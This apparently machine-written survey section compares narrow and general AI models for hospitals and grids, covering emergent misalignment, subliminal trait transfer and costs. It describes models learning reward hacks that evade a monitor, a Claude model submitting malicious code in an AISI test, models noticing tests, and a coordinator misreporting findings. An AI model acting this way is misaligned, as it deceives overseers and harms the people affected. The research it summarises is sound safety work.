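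Domingues and colleagues built a broader test with 3,202 items covering eight kinds of behaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous content. They tested eight open-weight models, each fine-tuned separately on 13 datasets. They left out items on the same subject as the fine-tuning, so a model trained on insecure code wasn't tested on requests for malware. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained control models on the same questions with good answers. The controls showed almost no rise in misalignment, which suggests that the bad answers cause the misalignment, not fine-tuning in general. However, they trained each model only once on each dataset.

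Models with nearly the same overall rates of misalignment could misbehave in different ways. Earlier research found that models trained on insecure code tended to seek control and violate privacy, while those trained on wrong advice tended to recommend harmful things. A hospital that checked a specialised model only by its overall score could miss the kind of misbehaviour that mattered most to it.

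It isn't clear how easily a developer can reverse the effect. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice and then on safe advice. Forty safe examples seemed enough to restore good behaviour, and the model stayed well behaved even after further training on risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared and they could misalign the model again. They also found no strong sign of misalignment on a standard test of openly harmful requests, so a developer who relied only on such a test might miss the problem.

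Researchers have proposed three main explanations:

1. **A hidden persona.** A general model has learned to imitate many kinds of people, including malicious ones, and the fine-tuning strengthens a malicious character.
2. **Implied intent.** The model infers from the examples what sort of assistant would give such answers, then behaves like that assistant elsewhere. The classroom control fits this explanation well.
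3. **The training process.** Something about how fine-tuning changes a network makes broad misbehaviour a likely result.

Some evidence favours the first explanation. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that separately fine-tuned models show similar patterns of internal activity when they misbehave, and that changing those patterns influences their behaviour. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues used models' internal activity on each test question before narrow fine-tuning to partly predict how misaligned the answers would be afterwards. But Domingues and colleagues point out that different teams have tested the explanations on different models and data, so nobody can yet choose between them.

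If the tendency comes partly from the general model, fine-tuning a general model carries different risks from training a specialist from scratch. A language model fine-tuned to write mammogram reports has malicious characters that could be brought out, while a network trained only on mammograms has none. Evidence of emergent misalignment is therefore more a reason not to call fine-tuned models narrow than a reason to reject narrow models. To confirm this, researchers would have to repeat the experiments on language models trained from the start on a single domain. Those models would still have learned from people's writing, and might have picked up some of the same characters.

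### Traits passed on through unrelated data

Distillation can transfer unwanted traits even when the training examples look harmless. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) told a model that it loved owls and had it generate lists of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a number and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on 10,000 of the lists. The fine-tuned copy named the owl as its favourite animal in over 60% of its answers, up from 12% before fine-tuning.

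The researchers repeated the experiment with a teacher they had misaligned by training it on insecure code. They filtered out numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The student still gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions almost 10% of the time, while the original model gave none.

The transfer generally worked only when the teacher and student came from the same base model. A little algebra shows why. Let t be the small change in parameters that gave the teacher its trait. For any training input, let J be the table of numbers that describes how the model's outputs change when its parameters change. The teacher's outputs then differ from the base model's by about Jt. If a student starts from the same base model and takes one small training step to match those outputs, using squared error, its own parameters change by

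s = η JᵀJt

where η is the size of the step. To see whether the student moves in the teacher's direction, multiply the two changes together:

s · t = η |Jt|²

The right-hand side is a square times a positive number, so it can't be negative. The student therefore moves towards the teacher, or at least not away from it, whatever the input is about. A student built on a different base model has a different J, so the argument doesn't apply. The algebra covers only one small step, but the experiments suggest that the effect can survive much longer training.

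If a developer distils a drug-interaction checker from a general model, the checker could inherit a trait that reading every training example would not reveal and filtering out other subjects would not remove. Using a general model from a different model family than the checker would probably prevent this, though the checker could still copy mistakes that are visible in the examples. A specialist made by pruning a general model keeps some of that model's parameters, so it may inherit its traits more directly.

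The effects of an inherited trait depend on what the specialist can output. A checker that can return only "interaction" or "no interaction" can't give advice about electricity. It might still make more errors, but the hospital could test for those with known interactions. The teachers in these experiments also had strong traits that the researchers chose, and an ordinary well-behaved teacher may have much less to pass on.

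### Removing behaviour learned from a faulty reward

Developers could also try to remove bad behaviour from a model without changing its other abilities. Ward, Hu and colleagues did this for reward hacking (*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, 2026).

Subtracting reward whenever a monitor, a program that flags cheating, catches a model can teach the model to cheat in ways the monitor misses. In one of the researchers' tests, this happened even with a small language model (135 million parameters) on a limited task, answering simple questions such as what colour a banana is. The model got 1 point for the right answer and, through a deliberate flaw in the reward, 0.1 points for each use of "indeed", "actually", "exactly" or "quite". The monitor flagged every one of these words except "indeed". When the researchers penalised flagged answers, the model learned to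 say "indeed" consistently.

Their method, called GRAFT, uses the monitor to decide where the model learns and leaves the reward alone. It is related to the method by which Shilov and colleagues reserved part of a network for an unwanted subject. It adds two sets of neurons to a pretrained model, whose other parameters don't change, and works like this:

1. The model attempts the task with both sets switched on.
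2. If the monitor doesn't flag an attempt, both sets learn from it.
3. If the monitor flags it, only the second set learns from it, with twice the usual strength.
4. The first set also trains by itself, usually on similar tasks where cheating is impossible.
5. After training, the developer deletes the second set.

Avoiding the monitor earns the model nothing extra, so it has no reason to switch to hidden forms of cheating.

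The main test used an 8-billion-parameter model and an arithmetic puzzle. The model had to combine given numbers to reach a target, using each number once. For example, it could make 16 from 2, 3 and 10 as 2 × 3 + 10. It returned its solution and the program that checked it, so it could cheat by writing a check that always passed, by removing the rule about using each number once, or by changing the puzzle. The monitor detected only the first of these methods.

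| Training method | Attempts that cheated |
|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | More than half |
| Penalty for flagged cheating | About 26% |
| GRAFT's added neurons, but without using the monitor | About 22% |
| GRAFT | Almost none |

The penalised model had stopped using the first trick and was removing the rule instead, so a developer who relied on the monitor would have thought the model was honest. The GRAFT model also had a solve rate about 16 percentage points higher than the model it started from, on a version of the puzzles where cheating was impossible.

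Ward and colleagues then trained a 32-billion-parameter model to imitate records of coding work, half of which involved cheating, and labelled only a fifth of the cheating. When they told the resulting model to cheat on 99 new tasks, it never did. The untrained model and a model trained on data with all the cheating removed each cheated on about 30%. Without the instruction to cheat, most methods rarely led to cheating, so GRAFT had little advantage. The researchers ran each method only once in this test, and they acknowledge that ignoring such an instruction may not always be desirable.

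GRAFT also often left a model worse at its real task than simpler methods such as a penalty did, possibly because the deleted neurons had learned something useful. And it can fail when the cheating the monitor misses is too different from the cheating it catches. The researchers deliberately chose tasks on which penalties backfire, and they didn't measure how often that happens in practice.

The method works on general models, so it slightly weakens the case for replacing them. It may work best on bounded tasks, where it's easier to list some ways of cheating and build a cheat-proof version of the task. But it only works if there is bad behaviour to flag. When the coin was always at the end of the level, an agent with the wrong aim behaved perfectly throughout training, so a monitor would have had nothing to catch.

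### Whether breadth helps a model understand intentions

Someone could object that narrow training makes misalignment more likely, because a narrow system doesn't learn what people want. The agent in the boat had not learned that a race is meant to be finished. A general model would have learned this, and could tell the developer that the score was rewarding the wrong thing. The same knowledge helps it work out what a nurse means by getting a patient ready to go home.

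This objection is reasonable for open-ended tasks, but a model can understand an intention without acting on it. During a security test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project. According to *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), when researchers replayed the scenario, telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person didn't make it attack less often. When asked separately, it often said that attacking would be harmful, so a lack of understanding wasn't the main problem. Newer Claude models attacked less, which suggests that developers can improve behaviour without narrowing a model. But they also said more often that they were being tested, so they might behave differently outside a test.

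A model's breadth may also create some of the danger. If the explanation based on implied intent is right, emergent misalignment happens because the model is good at inferring what people mean. It infers a malicious assistant from undisclosed security flaws, but not from the same flaws in a lesson. A model too narrow to make that distinction could learn to write insecure code without becoming more broadly misaligned.

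Whether narrow training reduces misalignment also depends on how misalignment is defined. On a strict reading of Shah and colleagues' definition, the boat agent's behaviour is a mistake rather than misalignment, because the agent couldn't know that it was acting against anyone's intent. Narrow training could then lower the rate of misalignment simply by turning some misaligned behaviour into mistakes. That would matter to people worried about losing control of AI, since a system that doesn't know it is doing wrong has no reason to hide it, but it wouldn't help a patient who receives the wrong treatment.

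Broad understanding probably adds little protection in a bounded task whose outcomes people can check, because the developer can find a bad reward by comparing the system's decisions with what later happened. Where nobody can check the outcome, a system that understands the purpose of the work could be safer, but only if it acts on that understanding.

### What a direct test would compare

Researchers could test both halves of the argument by giving different systems the same job, such as balancing supply and demand on a simulated power grid. They would need to compare at least four systems:

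1. A model trained from scratch on data about the grid.
2. A general model fine-tuned on the same data.
3. A small model distilled from the fine-tuned one.
4. The general model with instructions but no fine-tuning.

The systems should be about equally good at the job, because a weak system might fail to exploit a flaw only because it lacked skill. The researchers would then train all four further with the same faulty reward. For example, the reward could depend on how many overloads the sensors report, so a system could gain by switching off a sensor. In a second version, the reward would be correct but the training data would leave the aim unclear, as in the coin game.

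To measure how likely misalignment is, the researchers would give every system the same few controls and count how often each one exploited the flaw or pursued the wrong aim. To measure the harm, they would gradually give each one access to other simulated systems, such as email, a code editor and the operators' network, and record how far the damage spread. They should also ask the systems that use language about unrelated subjects, and check their answers against those of a comparison group trained on sound data. Each system would need several training runs, because runs on the same data can turn out differently.

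If the model trained from scratch exploited the flaw as often as the others but did no more damage as its access grew, narrow training would reduce the harm from misalignment but not its likelihood. If the general model did equally little damage under tight access restrictions, the operator could get the same protection by restricting it instead of replacing it. The case for breadth would be strongest if the general model detected the faulty sensor reward and reported it to the operators, even when exploiting the flaw would have earned more reward.

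## The cost of many narrow models and the effect of combining them

A hospital that replaces one general system with thirty narrow tools has to obtain, test and update all thirty, and it needs a way to send each case to the right tool. The expense can be worthwhile when the tools handle many cases, but a general system will often be cheaper for dozens of rare tasks. Combining the tools also raises a safety problem, because an easy way to coordinate them is to use a general model to control them.

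### Costs over five years

Suppose a hospital network plans to use AI for five years and faces the following costs for each task. The figures are invented.

| Cost per task | Narrow model | General model |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting data and training, or connecting the general model | $200,000 | $50,000 |
| Validation before use | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Monitoring and updates for five years | $250,000 | $150,000 |
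| Routing cases to the right model for five years | $50,000 | $0 |
| Fixed total | $600,000 | $300,000 |
| Computing for each case | $0.01 | $0.21 |

Validation costs the same for both because the hospital has to test the general model separately in every role. The narrow model costs $300,000 more in total but saves $0.20 on each case, so it becomes cheaper after

$300,000 / $0.20 = 1.5 million cases

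or 300,000 cases a year. A task with 2 million cases a year would cost $0.7 million with a narrow model and $2.4 million with a general one. Forty rare tasks with 500 cases a year each would cost about $24 million with narrow models and $12 million with a general one. The hospital might also have too few examples of those tasks to train narrow models at all.

Errors can affect the total cost far more than computing does. If an error costs $1,000 and the narrow model makes one fewer per 1,000 cases, it saves another $1 per case and pays for itself after only 250,000 cases. If it makes one more error per 1,000 cases, it never pays for itself.

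The result also depends on how often the general model changes. If its supplier replaced it every year and the hospital repeated the full validation each time, four more validations would add $400,000 per task. The general model would then cost more than the narrow one even for rare tasks. Modular pretraining could produce several restricted models in one training run, but the hospital would still have to validate each one.

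### Why traffic matters

In *Cost-Optimal Foundation Model Deployment Portfolio for Transportation Management*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for the cheapest way to run five jobs in a traffic control centre, including watching cameras for wrong-way drivers and writing incident reports. The computing for their cheapest plan cost $34 a month. It used open-weight models, run by online services, for four jobs and a closed model for the incident reports. Using closed models for all five jobs cost at least $1,110 a month.

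Nearly all of that difference came from the cameras, because the only closed model the researchers considered for them cost $1,102 a month. A purpose-built image detector would have cost less than $1, but they assumed it missed 11% of dangerous events, above their 10% limit. They chose the quality and safety figures for illustration, so the study can't show whether a narrow detector is good enough. Most of the other options were general models.

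Cheng and colleagues also calculated when a centre should buy its own hardware instead of paying for each query:

break-even queries per hour = monthly hardware cost / (hours per month × price per query)

For the cameras, the break-even point is $44.44 / (720 × $0.0002), or about 309 images an hour. The centre processed only 200 an hour, so the online service was cheaper. The formula leaves out electricity and staff, which would raise the break-even point.

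Small models run on much cheaper hardware. *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* (2025) puts the hardware for one small model at about $2,000 and for one very large model at about $240,000. But even cheap hardware is a poor investment if it is used too little. *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026) estimates that one graphics card would take about 24 years to pay for itself at a million tokens a day. At 30 million tokens a day, it would take less than a year.

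A hospital can reduce this waste by running several narrow models on one machine. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) reports that, when traffic is very low, certain open-weight models cost about $7.60 per million tokens to run on a shared server and twice as much on a dedicated one. It also reports that suppliers of general models often charge about half price for work that can wait, which makes it harder for a hospital to save money by running its own models.

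### How specialists go out of date

A specialist model can lose accuracy when its inputs change, as the weather model AIFS did. Even if its accuracy holds, general models can overtake it because they keep improving.

This seems to have happened to two education models that *ELBench* (Jiang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared with seven general ones. The education models' developers had trained a large general model further for teaching. Within months of the education models' release, ordinary updates had brought general models up to or beyond their scores on education tasks. However, *ELBench* didn't test the general model that the education models were built from, so it couldn't measure how much the extra training had added.

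A specialist model is fine-tuned from one version of a general model, so it doesn't improve when newer versions come out. If specialisation adds 6 points on some test and new general models gain 1 point a month, the specialist model's lead lasts six months. To regain it, the developer has to fine-tune a newer general model, and every hospital that uses the specialist model has to validate the new version. A hospital doesn't have to replace a specialist model that still works well, but it may be paying extra for one that no longer outperforms general models.

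Jiang and colleagues expect specialist models to stay ahead of general ones for longer in fields where answers are easy to check, such as mathematics, code and clinical diagnosis. Developers can keep improving a model against those answers. This is harder in teaching, where experts disagree on what counts as good judgement. Much teaching material is also public, so general models have probably already learned from it. By this reasoning, a mammogram reader trained on private images with biopsy results should stay ahead longer than a chatbot trained on medical textbooks. But specialists can lose their lead even where answers are easy to check, as when OpenAI's general model o3 overtook its coding specialist o1-ioi.

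### Sending each case to the right specialist

A set of narrow models needs a router to assign each case to a model. If the router sends 96.5% of heart patients to the heart model and that model detects 95% of their problems, the combined system detects only about 92%, unless another model detects some of the rest.

The router can itself be narrow. Levine, Santerre and colleagues (2025), in *PRISM-Consult*, built one for emergency departments. It chooses among five specialist models, which cover the heart and blood vessels, the lungs, the digestive system, muscles and bones, and anxiety. The router is a logistic regression, a simple statistical model that can't write or plan. It reads up to five early events in a patient's record, such as symptoms and test orders, estimates a probability for each specialty and follows these rules:

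1. If the probability for the heart or lungs is at least 0.70, consult only the most probable specialist.
2. Otherwise, if any probability is at least 0.30, consult the two most probable specialists.
3. Otherwise, consult all five.

The router consulted 1.565 specialists per patient on average, which saved about 69% of the computation needed to consult all five. It consulted a heart or lung specialist for 96.5% of the patients who needed one, short of the 98% target. Levine and colleagues also report that the router always included a correct specialist, which conflicts with the 96.5% figure because each patient in their data had only one correct specialty.

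The study barely tested patients with several problems at once. It also included only patients whose final diagnosis fell within the five specialties, so it can't show what would happen to someone with a stroke or poisoning. Adding specialists would cover more patients, but the developers would have to retrain and retest the router each time.

### A general model as coordinator

A general model can coordinate specialists more flexibly. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Specialist Models Still Matter*, describe HetMedAgent, which combines GPT-4o, specialist models and clinicians. For heart patients, it works like this:

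1. GPT-4o reads the patient's information and decides which specialist models to use.
2. One specialist interprets a heart ultrasound report and another interprets an electrocardiogram. Each writes a finding and gives a confidence score.
3. A program weights the findings by the specialists' confidence and by how well they agree.
4. GPT-4o uses the weighted findings to predict the patient's risk of admission to hospital, the likely cause and the severity.
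5. If the system's uncertainty is above 0.5, a clinician reviews the prediction.

The uncertainty score is an average of three numbers:

uncertainty = [(1 − highest specialist confidence) + disagreement + incoherence of the reasoning] / 3

With a highest confidence of 0.8, disagreement of 0.3 and incoherence of 0.4, the uncertainty is 0.3, so the case doesn't go to a clinician. This rule could miss dangerous errors, because two specialists can both be confident in the same wrong answer. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the confidence score measures how certain a model is of its words, not whether the finding is clinically correct. The score also doesn't account for how serious an error would be.

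On 613 cases, GPT-4o alone had an average AUROC of 0.671. Adding both specialist models raised it to 0.798. Replacing GPT-4o with any of five other general models as coordinator gave scores between 0.764 and 0.791, so the specialists mattered more than the choice of coordinator. The system referred 114 cases (18.6%) to clinicians, and its predictions were more accurate on the cases it didn't refer. These scores don't include corrections by clinicians, so they don't show how well the system and clinicians would perform together. The heart cases also came mainly from one institution.

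### Small models inside AI agents

*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (Belcak, Heinrich and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar division of labour to save money. An AI agent may call a language model hundreds of times to finish a job, and many of the calls are for repetitive tasks, such as extracting a date or writing a command in a fixed format. The researchers, who work at the chip company NVIDIA, estimate that a model with 7 billion parameters costs 10 to 30 times less to run than one with 70 to 175 billion.

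The researchers suggest that a developer start with a large model, record its calls, remove private information and group similar requests. The developer then fine-tunes a small model for each group, typically on 10,000 to 100,000 examples, and retrains the small models and the router as needs change. The researchers estimate that small specialists could reliably handle 40%, 60% and 70% of the calls in three existing agents. They based these estimates on what the agents do and didn't replace the models and measure the results.

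The small models are cheaper, but they usually begin as general ones, so they are not necessarily narrow. Belcak and colleagues acknowledge that it is harder to keep a specialist model's hardware busy and that developers often overlook the cost of the staff who maintain it. They think "the jury is still out" on whether central general models will remain cheaper.

NVIDIA (2025) published a reply from a reader who pointed out that some people expect reasoning models to replace these carefully arranged workflows. Belcak agreed that people make this argument but replied that small models can reason too. The reader gave another reason to use small models: many financial companies can't send private data to an outside AI service.

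The proposal keeps general models for some tasks. Arize's *NVIDIA’s Peter Belcak Distills Why Small Language Models are the Future* recommends keeping a strong general model for deciding and planning. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025) likewise reserves large models for the hardest cases, including safety-critical judgement. A hospital following this advice would therefore still use a general model where its errors could do the most harm.

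### Whether a general coordinator brings back the risks

A general coordinator that can act freely brings back most of the risks that narrow models were meant to remove, while one that can only choose from a short list brings back few of them. Someone who can type anything to the coordinator can ask for whatever it knows, even if all the specialists behind it are harmless. A misaligned coordinator could also misreport a specialist's finding or combine safe tools in a harmful way.

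HetMedAgent limits these dangers by only making recommendations, which clinicians can override. However, it still lets GPT-4o write free text. Its designers also acknowledge that sending patients' data to a commercial service raises privacy concerns, even with identifying details removed.

A hospital could restrict the coordinator further by accepting only the names of specialists to consult from it. A faulty coordinator could then delay or misdirect a case, but it couldn't give advice about poisons or send an email. Belcak and colleagues also describe agents in which ordinary code, not a language model, decides which model to call. Such code can't form plans of its own, but it can handle only the situations its programmers foresaw.

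### A set of tools or a general agent

Drexler's proposal to provide general abilities through many AI services raises the same problem on a larger scale. He and his critics disagree about whether the services would remain a set of tools or come to act as a single agent.

Drexler argues that a group of systems with separate jobs need not have one overall goal. Some services can propose plans while others compete to find flaws in them. If the reviewing services have different information and no memory of earlier rounds, collusion between them will be difficult. Other writers who find the services model plausible add that people could keep control of important decisions without slowing the work much, because AI advisers would do most of the thinking and people would check the result.

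Critics reply that dividing a system into parts doesn't stop the whole from acting as an agent. Someone could call each lobe of the human brain a service, but a person still has goals. A coordinator that carries out complex plans would probably need training on long tasks, which could give it long-term aims. Merging services that need similar skills might also be more efficient.

Competition could also lead companies to remove people from decisions. If a chief executive can no longer improve on an AI system's advice, a company may save time by letting the system decide. The company might then give the combined services an open-ended goal, such as maximising shareholder value. Drexler agrees that this would be dangerous. The order in which services arrive also matters, because narrow tools that solve dangerous technical problems could appear before services able to oversee them.

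The critics are right that narrow components don't guarantee a safe whole, but their argument is much stronger for some combinations than for others. HetMedAgent makes predictions about a patient and stops. A system that ran a power grid for months, remembered its plans and commissioned new tools without approval would be much closer to an agent, however narrow each tool was. Researchers could test how much a system relies on the general model that coordinates its tools by replacing that model with fixed rules. If performance hardly fell, the operator could do without the model. A sharp fall would mean that much of the system's ability lay in the coordinator, where safety tests of the separate tools would miss it.

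### Spending more on the riskiest tasks

Safer systems may cost much more, which could put careful developers at a disadvantage. *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?*, a forum post, argues that this matters less if they use the expensive systems only where a mistake could be catastrophic. The extra cost is

extra cost = share of tasks × (cost multiplier − 1)

If all tasks originally cost the same and 0.1% of them become 100 times as expensive, the total cost rises by 0.001 × 99, or 9.9%. The extra money could pay for closer monitoring or a more thoroughly vetted model. A developer could identify the most critical tasks, or reorganise the work so that only a few steps are critical, much as companies give only a few employees direct access to the bank account.

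The post's author accepts that some readers will find the idea obvious, since people already tend to spend more on safety where the stakes are higher. The author also acknowledges that risk might be spread across too many tasks for the idea to work, but doesn't expect this. A reader asked whether the "top" tasks were the riskiest ones or those that used the most capable models, and pointed out that developers already check prompts for dangerous uses. The author replied that they were the tasks where reliability matters most, such as work on a database for a nuclear weapons programme.

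The benefit depends on finding the tasks that carry most of the risk. Suppose 0.1% of tasks carry 80% of the risk, and a safer system removes 90% of the risk from any task it handles. Using it for all of those tasks would cut total risk by 72%. If the developer found only enough of them to cover 40% of total risk, the reduction would be 36%. If risk were spread evenly across all tasks, using the safer system for 0.1% of them would cut total risk by only 0.09%.

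Some dangerous tasks are easy to identify, such as changing the settings on a power grid, but others look routine, such as answering a question about a headache that turns out to be a stroke. A hospital could use carefully validated narrow models for the dangerous, bounded tasks it can identify and a general system for other work. In the five-year example, a narrow model for a rare task costs about $300,000 more than a general one, so it would be worth buying if it prevented a single error costing more than that.
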